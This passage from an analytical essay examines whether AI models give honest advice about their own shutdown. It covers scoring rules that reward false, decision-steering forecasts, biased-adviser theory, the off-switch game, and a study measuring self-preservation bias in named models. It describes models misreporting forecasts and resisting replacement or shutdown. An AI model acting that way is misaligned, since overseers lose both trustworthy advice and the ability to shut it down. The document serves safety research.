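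This is easier than it sounds because people can say what they would do. For example, a doctor can write down a treatment before seeing the system's prediction, then reconsider after reading the prediction. Before a system goes into use, doctors can also see its predictions and say what they would prescribe, while a colleague who hasn't seen the predictions chooses the actual treatment.

The laboratories could use the 100-case record in the same way. Suppose that boards see a new model's advice in a rehearsal, and say that they would shut down 60 of the 80 models with mild faults and 18 of the 20 with severe ones. From the losses in the record, the average loss would then be

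(60 × 10 + 20 × 15 + 18 × 60 + 2 × 90)/100 = 21.6.

The boards' actual decisions led to an average loss of 24.7, so the advice should reduce the loss by about 3.1 per case. This estimate doesn't require anyone to act on the advice, but it assumes that advice affects the loss only through the decision and that boards would do what they said in the rehearsal. If they left some of these shutdowns unfinished, the reduction would be smaller and might disappear.

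### Why shutdown records are thin

Real records are likely to be much less informative than this one. A laboratory deploys few models, and it often retires a model because it has a better one ready. Users can switch to the new model, so their losses are a poor guide to what they would lose if a faulty model were shut down without a replacement. Models also differ from one generation to the next, and a fault that was mild in a chatbot may be severe in a model that controls other software.

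The most informative cases, in which a model with a severe fault was allowed to continue, are also the rarest. The estimate of 90 for continuing with a severe fault is an average over only four models in the record. If losses in such cases have a standard deviation of 40, that average has a standard error of 20, which alone makes the value of continuing uncertain by about 4. Boards that made better decisions would leave even less evidence. If they had shut down all 20 models with severe faults, there would be no average to replace the 90, and the adjustment could not be made.

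Losses after a shutdown may also go unmeasured, since the laboratory loses contact with many of the users who leave. Boeken and colleagues extend their method to missing outcomes, but only if the recorded variables explain which outcomes are missing. A laboratory with records only of the users who stayed in touch could not meet that condition. It would have to follow a sample of the others for some months after the shutdown, and decide to do this before the model stopped running.

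## What rewarding accuracy does to advice that steers a decision

A laboratory could try to get honest forecasts from its model by rewarding accuracy. This works well for most forecasts, because they don't affect the events they predict. But when a forecast steers a decision, the same reward can lead the model to push for whichever option has the more predictable outcome.

### Why honesty pays when a forecast has no effect

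A scoring rule gives a forecast a number once the outcome is known. Glenn Brier published a well-known one for weather forecasts in 1950. If the forecaster gives an event the probability f, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is −(f − y)². The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

−p(1 − f)² − (1 − p)f² = −(f − p)² − p(1 − p).

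The forecast affects only the term (f − p)², which is zero when f = p. For an event with a 30% chance, the honest forecast has an expected score of −0.21, compared with −0.25 for a forecast of 50% and −0.30 for a forecast of 0. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train language models on the same quantity with the sign reversed.

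These guarantees assume that the forecaster can't influence the event. Boeken and colleagues note that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules relies on it. If the forecaster can influence the event, the term p(1 − p) also matters. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain event, so the forecaster can raise its score by making the event more predictable.

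### Steering a decision with a false forecast

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how this can corrupt a decision. In their example, the chance of success is 50% under one action, A, and 25% under another, B. The decision-maker asks for a forecast for each and takes the action with the higher figure. Boeken and colleagues work out the Brier scores:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected score |
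|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (true) | 0.25 (true) | A | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 (false) | 0.25 (true) | B | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by understating A's prospects, even though this halves the chance of success. Outcomes won't reveal the lie, because nobody took action A and the forecast for the action taken was correct.

Switching to another symmetric scoring rule doesn't help. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, whether or not the decision-maker wants them. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead them to the best action and describe it honestly. Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that symmetry is attractive because it lets an institution reward accuracy without first deciding how much it values every possible outcome.

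Markets that pay for improving on earlier forecasts create a related temptation. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. An expert knows that the first figure should be 70% and that the second is right. If the expert is honest, the manager hires the second developer, and the expert earns nothing because the market's forecast was already correct. If the expert instead pushes the second developer's figure below 70%, the manager hires the first. Under the Brier score, the expert can then expect to earn 0.01 for correcting the first figure from 60% to 70%. Similarly, a model that knew more than anyone else about its own day-to-day operation would profit from a decision to keep it running, because it could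 improve most on other people's forecasts of what would happen if it continued.

### Which option is easier to predict

Shutdown can be harder to predict than continued operation, even though a model that isn't running can't fail in new ways. A laboratory may have years of data on continued operation and none on how its users would react to a shutdown. Which option is easier to predict can also depend on exactly what the board asks the model to forecast.

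Suppose the losses from the two options are as follows, which gives the usual averages of 20 and 30:

| | Possible losses | Expected loss | Honest score for the size of the loss | Honest score for which loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 or 40, equally likely | 20 | −400 | −0.25 |
| Continue | 20 (99%) or 1,020 (1%) | 30 | −9,900 | −0.01 |

Under the first kind of score, the model states the expected loss from each option, and its score is minus the squared difference between its figure for the option the board chooses and the actual loss. The model does best by stating the true average, and its expected score is then minus the variance of the loss. The rare disaster makes that variance enormous if the model continues running, so its expected score is higher if the board shuts it down, which is also the better decision.

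The second kind is the Brier score of the model's forecast of which of the two possible losses will occur. An event with a 1% chance is far easier to forecast than one with an even chance, so the model now scores better if the board keeps it running. It could claim that a shutdown has an 80% chance of causing a loss of 40. The board would then put the expected loss from shutdown at 32 and keep the model running. That would cost the laboratory 10 on average, and the claim would never be tested.

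The first scoring method can also distort advice. If both possible losses from continuing were 15 lower, the expected loss would be 15 and continuing would be the better option. The variance would still be 9,900, so a model scored on the size of the loss would gain by exaggerating the danger of continuing and getting itself shut down. A board that knows only that the forecaster acts to maximize its score can't tell which option the advice is biased toward. To find out, the board would have to estimate how uncertain each option is, and it would normally rely on the forecaster for that.

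### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Rewards for accuracy also distort a single forecast that changes the probability of its own event. In the earlier example of departing customers, the only correct forecast was 40%, but a forecast of 0% scored best. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such conflicts are typical.

Let f(p) now be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published p. The expected Brier score is −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)). Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best-scoring forecast, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

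p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast would have no effect on the event, or if the forecast is exactly 50%. Suppose that publishing a probability p that a regulator will investigate the laboratory makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.2p. The correct forecast is 37.5%, but the best-scoring one is 33.3%, which makes the true probability about 36.7%.

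Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for every strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast in the interior of the range is both optimal and a fixed point. A small lie in the right direction nearly always scores better than a fixed point, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the change in the event's predictability is proportional to the departure from the fixed point.

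They also limit the error of the best-scoring forecast. Let L be the most that the event's probabilities can move for each unit of change in the forecast, and let G(p) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the true probabilities are p. If G's slope never exceeds M and its curvature is always at least γ, the error is at most LM/γ. M measures how much a forecaster can gain from a more predictable event, and γ measures how much it loses by misreporting. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the limit is L/2. In the regulator example, the limit is 10 percentage points and the actual error is about 3.

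With only two possible outcomes, an institution that knows L can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as it likes, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error below 0.01 when L is 1, the rule they construct makes accuracy near a probability of two-thirds over 100,000 times as important as accuracy near one half. The forecaster would still prefer some fixed points to others. In the bank-run example, it would favour the highest or the lowest, so it might make a run 90% likely and correctly forecast that probability.

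With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L. For small L, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to L. This limit applies to shutdown advice because the advice can lead to an orderly shutdown, half-measures or continued operation.

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using a quadratic score equivalent to Brier's and 948 randomly generated linear responses. The average error was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives an error of about that size. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The error correlated only moderately (0.31) with the strength of the forecast's influence. Because the responses are invented,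 the figures are weak evidence of how much a real public would distort a forecast, but they show that the problem isn't confined to extreme cases.

### Paying for good outcomes

Boeken and colleagues examine what a board can achieve by requesting a conditional forecast for each action. They assume that the forecast doesn't change the outcome of any given action, as when advice affects the loss only through the board's decision. Correct forecasts then exist, but ordinary scoring rules still fail to elicit them. In Othman and Sandholm's example, at least the forecast for the action taken was true, but Boeken and colleagues prove that under some decision rules even that forecast will be false.

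They give an example with the same true probabilities, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The decision-maker takes B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. A forecaster who reports 0.4 for both gets B chosen and has an expected score of −0.21, which is better than the −0.25 expected from honest forecasts. No sensible board would use this decision rule, but the theorem matters in practice for institutions that don't know how their decisions respond to forecasts, because they can't assume that an ordinary score makes any of the forecasts honest.

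If the board takes the action that looks best given the forecasts, a better method is to reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, as Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020. Here, the forecaster's score would be minus the laboratory's loss. Steering the board to a worse action would then lower the forecaster's own expected score, so honest forecasts are optimal.

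However, many dishonest forecasts are equally good. Forecasting losses of 20 and 30 leads the board to shut the model down, but so does forecasting losses of 0 and 1,000, and both pairs earn the same payment. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small reward for accuracy. They rescale the board's utility and the accuracy score to run from 0 to 1, then multiply the accuracy score by a weight Δ. The board must know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. Steering the board to a worse action then loses the forecaster more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy, so the forecaster does best by steering it to the best action. The accuracy reward then makes the true forecast for that action the only optimal one.

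In Othman and Sandholm's example, any weight below 0.25 works if a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. For a laboratory whose losses run from 0 to 100, the gap between 20 and 30 is 0.1 on that 0-to-1 scale, so the weight must be below 0.1. But the board is asking for advice because it doesn't know that gap. If it used a weight of 0.1 and the real gap were only 2 units, or 0.02, the forecaster could gain about 0.024 in accuracy, more than the 0.02 gap, by steering the board from an even chance to a near-certainty. The forecaster would again have an incentive to mislead, though only where the wrong decision does little harm.

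Rewarding the model according to the results is the most natural remedy for a single shutdown decision, because it requires neither repeated decisions nor randomization. But the board has to measure the results it cares about. If the losses of users who leave after a shutdown go unrecorded, for example, rewarding the model for low recorded losses encourages it to recommend shutdown too often. Hudson adds that an outcome might change what the decision-maker wants, or its ability to report what it wants.

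### Removing the advantage of easy events

Another solution is to score forecasters only on their avoidable error. For the Brier score, that is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, (f − p)², which is zero for any correct forecast, whether of a coin toss or a near-certainty. Boeken and colleagues call the average of this quantity over the actions taken the performative divergence. They prove that minimizing it leads to correct forecasts for every action that can occur. The theorem requires only that such forecasts exist, so it can apply even when the forecasts affect outcomes directly.

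The board doesn't know p, but it can estimate the divergence without bias if it has at least two outcomes for each action taken. Suppose an action has had n outcomes, and a share s of them were successes. The estimate for that action is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

With a forecast of 0.5 and two outcomes, the estimate is 0.25 if the outcomes agree and −0.25 if they differ. If the true probability is 0.5, the two cases are equally likely, so the estimate averages zero, which is the correct value. The method is valid for a sample of two, although a single estimate is very noisy.

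A laboratory that shuts down one model has only one outcome, and with one outcome the formula divides by zero. Several laboratories could pool their outcomes if they faced the same situation and used the same forecasts. Even then, the method removes the forecaster's reason to steer the decision but gives it no reason to be truthful about the rejected option. A forecaster with some other motive could mislead the board without lowering its own score.

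### Leaving the decision partly to chance

To reward honesty about every option, the board must give every option some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that this is necessary for honest forecasts to be the only optimal ones in a decision market. But randomising alone is not enough. Boeken and colleagues modify their contrived example so that the decision-maker picks an action by coin toss a third of the time. Honest forecasts then have an expected score of about −0.24, which is still worse than the roughly −0.22 expected from false forecasts of 0.4.

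Chen and colleagues propose dividing the score by the probability with which the decision-maker chose the action. If the decision-maker takes an action with probability d and the expected score for that action's forecast is s, the action contributes d × s/d = s to the total. Because d cancels out, the forecaster gains nothing by changing it. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest forecasts have a total expected score of −0.44 whatever probabilities the decision-maker uses, while understating A as 0.2 lowers the total to −0.53.

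Such payments can become very large. If the board follows the forecasts 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time, the score for the unlikely option is multiplied by 100. To keep every penalty or payment to at most 50 Brier points, the board would have to give each option at least a 2% chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of the least likely option approaches zero.

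For a shutdown decision, the randomness is a bigger problem than the payments. A board that asked for advice every month and shut the model down at random 1% of the time would have an 11% chance of an accidental shutdown within a year. It would also have to keep a dangerous model running if the random draw came out that way, and Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions. If the forecaster expects the board to overrule a draw that selects an unwelcome option, it has no incentive to be honest about that option.

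### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own remedy uses at least two forecasters and makes their scores sum to zero. Each receives its accuracy score minus the others' average. If one steers the decision towards a more predictable option, everyone's accuracy improves equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the Brier scores are:

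| Forecast risk of death | Extra care | Actual risk | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 20% | −0.65 |
| Just above 70% | yes | 20% | −0.41 |
| 70% | no | 90% | −0.13 |
| 20% | no | 90% | −0.58 |

The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, and at that forecast these patients don't get the care that would save most of them. Asking for two conditional forecasts doesn't help if there is only one forecaster. Honest forecasts of 90% risk without care and 20% with it lead to treatment and an expected score of −0.16. A forecaster who falsely claims that care would raise the risk to 95% prevents the treatment and gets a better expected score, −0.09.

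Now suppose there are two forecasters. For each option, the unit believes the more favourable forecast, and it then takes the better option. If both forecasters claim that the risk with care is 95%, one can gain by switching to the true figure of 20%. The unit then provides care, and the honest forecaster's expected score is −0.16 against the other's −0.72, a lead of 0.56. Understating the risk without care also fails. If both claim that this risk is only 10%, one can switch to the true figure of 90% and win by 0.64. The switch doesn't change the decision, because the unit still believes the 10% forecast.

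Hudson proves that this holds in general. If every forecaster knows the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium (a set of forecasts that no forecaster can improve on alone) the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for rejected options can still be wrong, but the size of the error is limited, because a rival can gain from a large error by getting the board to take that option. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this kind of honesty only if it is zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to arrive at such incentives by accident.

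A board might not want to believe the more optimistic of two forecasters, especially about a dangerous model. It can average their forecasts instead if its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more forecasters, a single honest one may be unable to move the average far enough to change the decision. Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that averaging still works if forecasters can form coalitions, because all the others can then combine to exploit a liar.

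The board could also randomise a little to encourage honesty about more options. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this lets the board exclude any option it would never accept. Precise options are safer than vague ones such as "shut down", which leave room for a forecaster to influence how the board carries them out. The board could find the best of 1,000 detailed plans in about ten comparisons by repeated halving.

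Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A small neural network generated the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences favoured the actions with the best forecasts. The training procedure deliberately allowed the forecasting model to learn from its effect on the decision. Models trained this way without competition became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model removed learned steering more effectively than training in which steering no longer brought any benefit. The experiments support the theory under favourable conditions, but Hudson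 acknowledges that they provide little evidence about complex environments.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet when the advisers are AI models. If the board consults two copies of one model that always give the same answer, both score zero whether or not they are honest, because neither can outscore the other. If the copies also shared a preference for staying in operation, the scores would give them no reason not to act on it. Coalitions are harmless in Hudson's theory because the members care only about their scores, and a conspiracy of all the forecasters can't raise their total. But it can't lower their total either, so forecasters who cared about something else could conspire to pursue it.

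Copies are less of a problem during training. In one version of Hudson's experiment, a model competed against an exact copy of itself and still learned to be accurate. The training step adjusted the model as if the copy's forecast were fixed. The danger is greater after training, if models choose their answers by reasoning about their scores and know that they are copies. Using models from different developers would help, but they would have different information, which the theorem doesn't cover. They may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data.

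### When a trained model would have such incentives

All of this assumes a forecaster that chooses its forecasts to maximize its expected score. Ordinary training on past events doesn't reward steering, because the outcomes are already fixed. If a model predicts whether a company lost customers after closing a product in 2019, its answer can't change what happened, and training moves the forecast towards the recorded result.

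The same can be true of new data that the model has influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that repeated retraining can lead to a fixed point without rewarding the model for choosing a more predictable one, because each round treats the latest outcomes as given.

Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to steer decisions. It might search through possible answers for the one with the highest expected score, either because developers built in the search or because the model learned to do it during training. A model trained only on past events might also learn the wrong rule and apply it where its answers have influence. When its answers can't affect events, "report what you believe" and "give the answer that will score best" produce identical forecasts, so good results in training don't show which rule the model has learned.

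Selection among models is easier to overlook because no model has to plan anything. Suppose a company tries several versions of a forecasting model on real decisions and keeps the one with the best record. In the laboratory example, a version that happened to exaggerate the risks of shutdown would score about −0.01 and an honest one −0.25, so the company would keep the version that misled its users. Competition between vendors could have the same effect if customers chose forecasters by their published accuracy. Reinforcement learning would also encourage steering if it rewarded accuracy on real decisions the model had influenced, since the model would get credit for easily predicted outcomes it had helped bring about.

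A model is unlikely to learn to steer shutdown decisions from its own shutdown, because the outcome is known only after it has stopped running. Developers could use that outcome to train its successor, or to retrain the stored weights if they restarted the model. Otherwise, the tendency would have to come from training on other forecasts. Developers could test for it there by checking whether a model's answers change when it is told that somebody will act on them.

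## Advice from a model with a stake in the answer

Rewards for accuracy can push a model's advice towards shutdown or away from it, depending on which option is easier to predict. A model that preferred to stay in operation would lean towards continuing, whichever option was easier to predict. But a recommendation to continue doesn't show that the model has this preference. The model may have a wrong figure, such as 40 instead of 20 for the laboratory's loss from an orderly shutdown. Or it may be playing a role that the prompt suggested. A model told that it is the company's flagship assistant may defend the product as a salesperson would, and stop doing so as soon as the prompt changes.

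The board can partly separate these explanations by varying the question. A model with a wrong figure should change its advice when somebody corrects the figure, and should make the same mistake about an identical model at another laboratory. A model with a preference for its own operation should keep recommending it after the correction, but judge the other laboratory's model fairly. If the advice comes from a role, it should change when the board removes the role from the prompt. These tests may not distinguish a preference from a wrong figure if the preference leads the model to overestimate the loss from the option it disfavours. "Preference" here means a stable tendency to favour continuing by more than the expected losses justify, and implies nothing about feelings.

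Even a weak preference against being switched off can change the model's advice when the board is unreliable. Suppose the model counts being switched off as an extra loss of s. In the example with half-measures, advising a shutdown had an expected loss of 50 − 30c. The model now treats that loss as 50 − 30c + sc, because the board completes the shutdown with probability c. It recommends a shutdown only if c exceeds 20/(30 − s). A stake of 5 therefore raises the threshold from 2/3 to 0.8. If the board's compliance is 0.75, this model advises it to continue, while an impartial model would advise a shutdown. The board could easily mistake the model's preference for a reasonable doubt about the board's compliance.

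### What a biased adviser can convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser with a known bias. In their setup, the adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't, sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff, and nobody can check what the adviser says. Suppose the board is choosing a retirement date rather than choosing between two options. The best date for the laboratory lies somewhere in the next 12 months. The model can identify that date, while the board considers every date in the period equally likely. The board's loss is the square of the distance between the date it chooses and the best date. The model's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen date and the model's own ideal, which is always one month after the laboratory's best date.

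If the board believed any exact date the model gave, the model would add a month to the best date. A board that knew this would subtract a month, the model would then add two, and no exact date would be believable. A vaguer answer can still be honest. Suppose the model says only "early" when the best date is in the first four months, or "late" when it is in the last eight. The board then picks the middle of the range, month 2 or month 8. If the best date is exactly month 4, the model prefers month 5, which is three months from either choice, so both answers are equally good for it. It does better by saying "early" for any earlier date and "late" for any later one, so it tells the truth.

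Crawford and Sobel proved that a biased adviser can convey only ranges of this kind. In the example, each range must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias. These are the most informative answers possible, with the typical error measured as the square root of the average squared error:

| Model's bias (months) | Ranges it can convey (months) | Typical error (months) |
|---|---|---|
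| 0 | the exact date | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0–2, 2–6, 6–12 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0–4, 4–12 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0–2, 2–12 | 2.6 |
| 3 or more | none | 3.5 |

"Early" is more precise than "late" because a model biased toward staying in service has less reason to recommend an early shutdown. With a bias of two months, "early" narrows the date to a two-month range, while "late" leaves a ten-month range. A board that knows the direction of its model's bias should likewise learn more from "shut down" than from "continue".

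The board might do better by letting the model choose the date. With a bias of one month, retirement would always come one month late, a smaller error than the typical two months under the best possible advice. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that delegating a decision often beats asking for advice when the bias is small. But the board would have to know the bias, because if it guessed wrong, it might hand control to a model that never wants to retire.

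An adviser also has more to gain from slanting its advice if it is sure the board will follow it. In the earlier choice between losses of 20 and 30, suppose the model values its own operation at 15. It then counts a gain of 15 − 10 = 5 whenever false advice to continue keeps it running. If the board follows the advice with probability q, and otherwise relies on engineers who would choose the shutdown, the expected gain is 5q. Suppose also that a later review might expose the false advice and lead to retraining, which the model counts as an expected loss of 2 whether or not the board listened. The model then expects to gain from false advice only if q is above 0.4. A promise to follow the model's advice would remove its doubts about compliance but increase its expected gain from misleading the board.

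### The off-switch game and the shutdown problem

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot in the game can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that a person can switch it off. The robot and the person have the same payoff, but the robot is unsure what it is.

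Suppose that keeping a model running rather than shutting it down is worth +20 to the laboratory with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the model continues without asking, the average payoff is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it leaves the decision to a board that knows the true value, the board keeps it running only in the good case, and the average payoff is 0.6 × 20 = 12. If the board decides wrongly with probability e, the average falls to 12 − 20e, so the model should defer as long as e is below 0.4. If the model were 90% sure of the good case, it should defer only if e were below 0.1, and if it were certain, it could gain nothing by deferring. The incentive to defer depends on the model's uncertainty and the board's error rate.

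A stake weakens the model's incentive to defer. If the model adds s to its payoff whenever it keeps running, bypassing the board is worth 4 + s, and deferring to a board that never makes mistakes is worth 12 + 0.6s. The model therefore does better by bypassing even a perfect board when s is above 20.

In the basic game the person knows more than the robot, while a board usually asks for advice because the model may know more. A model that shared the board's aims would still want to inform it honestly, since good information makes a wrong decision less likely. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the model's bias would be zero and it could convey the exact date. But the board doesn't know whether the model shares its aims, whereas in the game the robot shares the person's aims by assumption.

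The philosopher Elliott Thornley described a related difficulty in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). A safe agent should shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, should not try to cause or prevent the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether somebody presses the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. A model advising on its own shutdown can't avoid influencing the decision, because the board has asked it whether to press the button. The board can at most require that the model influence the decision only through evidence about the laboratory's losses.

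Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between futures in which they run for different lengths of time. Such a model would have no stake in when it is shut down. But it would also have no preference between shutting down and continuing, so the board would have to ask it which option is better for the laboratory rather than which one it would choose.

### One upgrade, judged from both sides

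Asking models whether they want to survive is unreliable, because training may have taught them to deny it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They prompted 23 models to judge 1,000 proposed software upgrades twice, once as the deployed system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. Each scenario listed both systems' scores on three to five standard tests. The replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points and typically by about 2. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge should have reached the same verdict.

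The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the deployed system when it is assigned the role of that system, but recommends the replacement when it is assigned the role of the replacement. A model that makes the same recommendation in both roles, whether for or against the upgrade, has a rate of zero.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
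| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 76.9% |
| grok-4-fast (non-reasoning version) | 77.7% |

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. A model that chose at random in each role would have a rate of 25%, but it would also vote against its own side in both roles 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that pattern extremely rare, so random answers explain little. General ability did not predict the rate either. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-5.2-Chat scored 90% and Mistral-Nemo 35%, yet both usually favoured whichever system the prompt called their own.

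When the gap in scores was small, models in the deployed role often cited switching costs, operational risks or their own proven reliability, none of which appeared in the scenario. In the other role, the same models dismissed such costs as negligible. The rate fell as the gap grew.

Some reluctance to upgrade is reasonable, so the models also judged the scenarios as outside evaluators of two other systems. These neutral verdicts often favoured the deployed system when the gap was small and the replacement when it was larger. Across all scenarios, verdicts from the candidate role agreed well with the neutral ones, but in the models with the highest rates, agreement between the deployed role and the neutral verdicts was weak or even negative. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from deployed systems resisting replacement, which is plausible for larger gaps.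 But the rate was highest for gaps below 2 points, where the neutral verdicts, at least from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, mostly favoured the deployed system, so the candidate's overselling seems to explain much of the inconsistency there.

The bias persisted even when keeping the old system was dangerous. In another version of the test, the deployed model was more likely than its replacement to write malicious or vulnerable code. The rate of bias rose in three of the six models tested and fell in the other three, but it stayed above 30% in all six.

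More reasoning before the answer reduced the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as tests on two versions of Qwen3-30B showed:

| Added to the prompt | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
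| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points across runs, so only the last figure in its column differs clearly from the first. The drop to 19.7% might mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, in which case reasoning helps less than it appears to. Asking the ordinary version to put the company first lowered its rate by 28 points. A board may therefore get noticeably different advice if it doesn't say whose interests count.

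Developers have since released successors to several of these models. The rate tripled from GPT-5.1-Chat to GPT-5.2-Chat, so these results are not a reliable guide to newer models.

### What a low rate can hide

A low rate may reflect good judgement or excessive deference. In a further test, Migliarini and colleagues used the models' real names and their published benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite Claude's stronger results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, in 51% to 100% of trials. These challengers included GPT-5, which had scored 68.6% on the science test, compared with Claude's 83.4%.

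A model that agreed to every replacement would have a self-preservation rate of zero, but its advice would contain no information. At the second laboratory, where the loss would be 35 from an orderly shutdown and 30 from continuing, following a recommendation to shut down made out of deference would increase the loss by 5. Deference is also a bias, and it makes advice less precise, as a preference for survival does.

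Training a model to defer can have other drawbacks. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of written principles. One set described a virtuous agent with autonomy and a sense of its own worth, and another described an agent subordinate to human authority. The subordinate models showed the fewest attitudes and behaviours that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, including unwillingness to let an overseer shut it down. But they were the most willing to help users with harmful requests, such as spreading misinformation or making weapons. Such a model might readily accept its own shutdown but be a poor adviser, because an executive who wanted a particular answer could probably get it.

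Role reversal also can't show whether a model allows for expected compliance. A model that doubted the company's ability to finish a migration might recommend the old system in both roles and would count as consistent. A model with no stake could have a high rate if it expected the company to treat the two roles differently. For example, if it thought that companies discount a candidate's praise of itself, it might overstate the case for the upgrade when it was the candidate, to leave the company with the right impression. To isolate compliance, researchers would have to keep the role fixed and vary the prompt's description of the company, such as whether it will carry out the recommendation automatically or only file it.

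### Ambiguous instructions and role-play

In staged tests, models from several developers have sometimes obstructed their own shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that one well-known case was better explained by ambiguous instructions than by a drive to survive. The model had been asked both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. Once the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model complied. If a strong drive to survive had caused the resistance, it should not have depended so much on wording. Other wordings reduced the resistance without ending it, so a mild preference for survival remains possible.

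One reply is that the theory behind such tests doesn't require a separate drive to survive. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, because an agent that is off can't finish anything. A model that worked this out again in every task would behave much like one with a lasting drive. On this view, clear instructions succeed because today's models give them more weight than the reasons for staying on, and that may change as developers train models on longer tasks. Defenders of the objection answer that the source of the goal still matters, because if it comes from the prompt, people can add a rule in plain language that shutdown always comes first.

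An agent halfway through a long project would be a poor choice of adviser on its own shutdown, because the shutdown would interrupt its task, which gives it a reason to favour continuing. A model consulted in a fresh session finishes its task when it answers, so the task gives it little reason to favour continuing.

The results of Migliarini and colleagues are open to a similar objection, because a model given the prompt "you are the deployed system" may take it as an invitation to argue for that side. The candidate in their scenarios isn't yet in operation, but models given that role argued for it too. The neutral control removes the role and the stake together, so it can't show which one causes the bias. A better control would be to have the model represent somebody else's deployed system. If the bias remained, advocacy would explain it. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their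 measure doesn't reveal underlying motives. A board that wants to remove the bias needs to know its cause, because rewriting the prompt can fix a bias that comes from the role, but a preference might persist under any prompt.

### Asking a model about its motive

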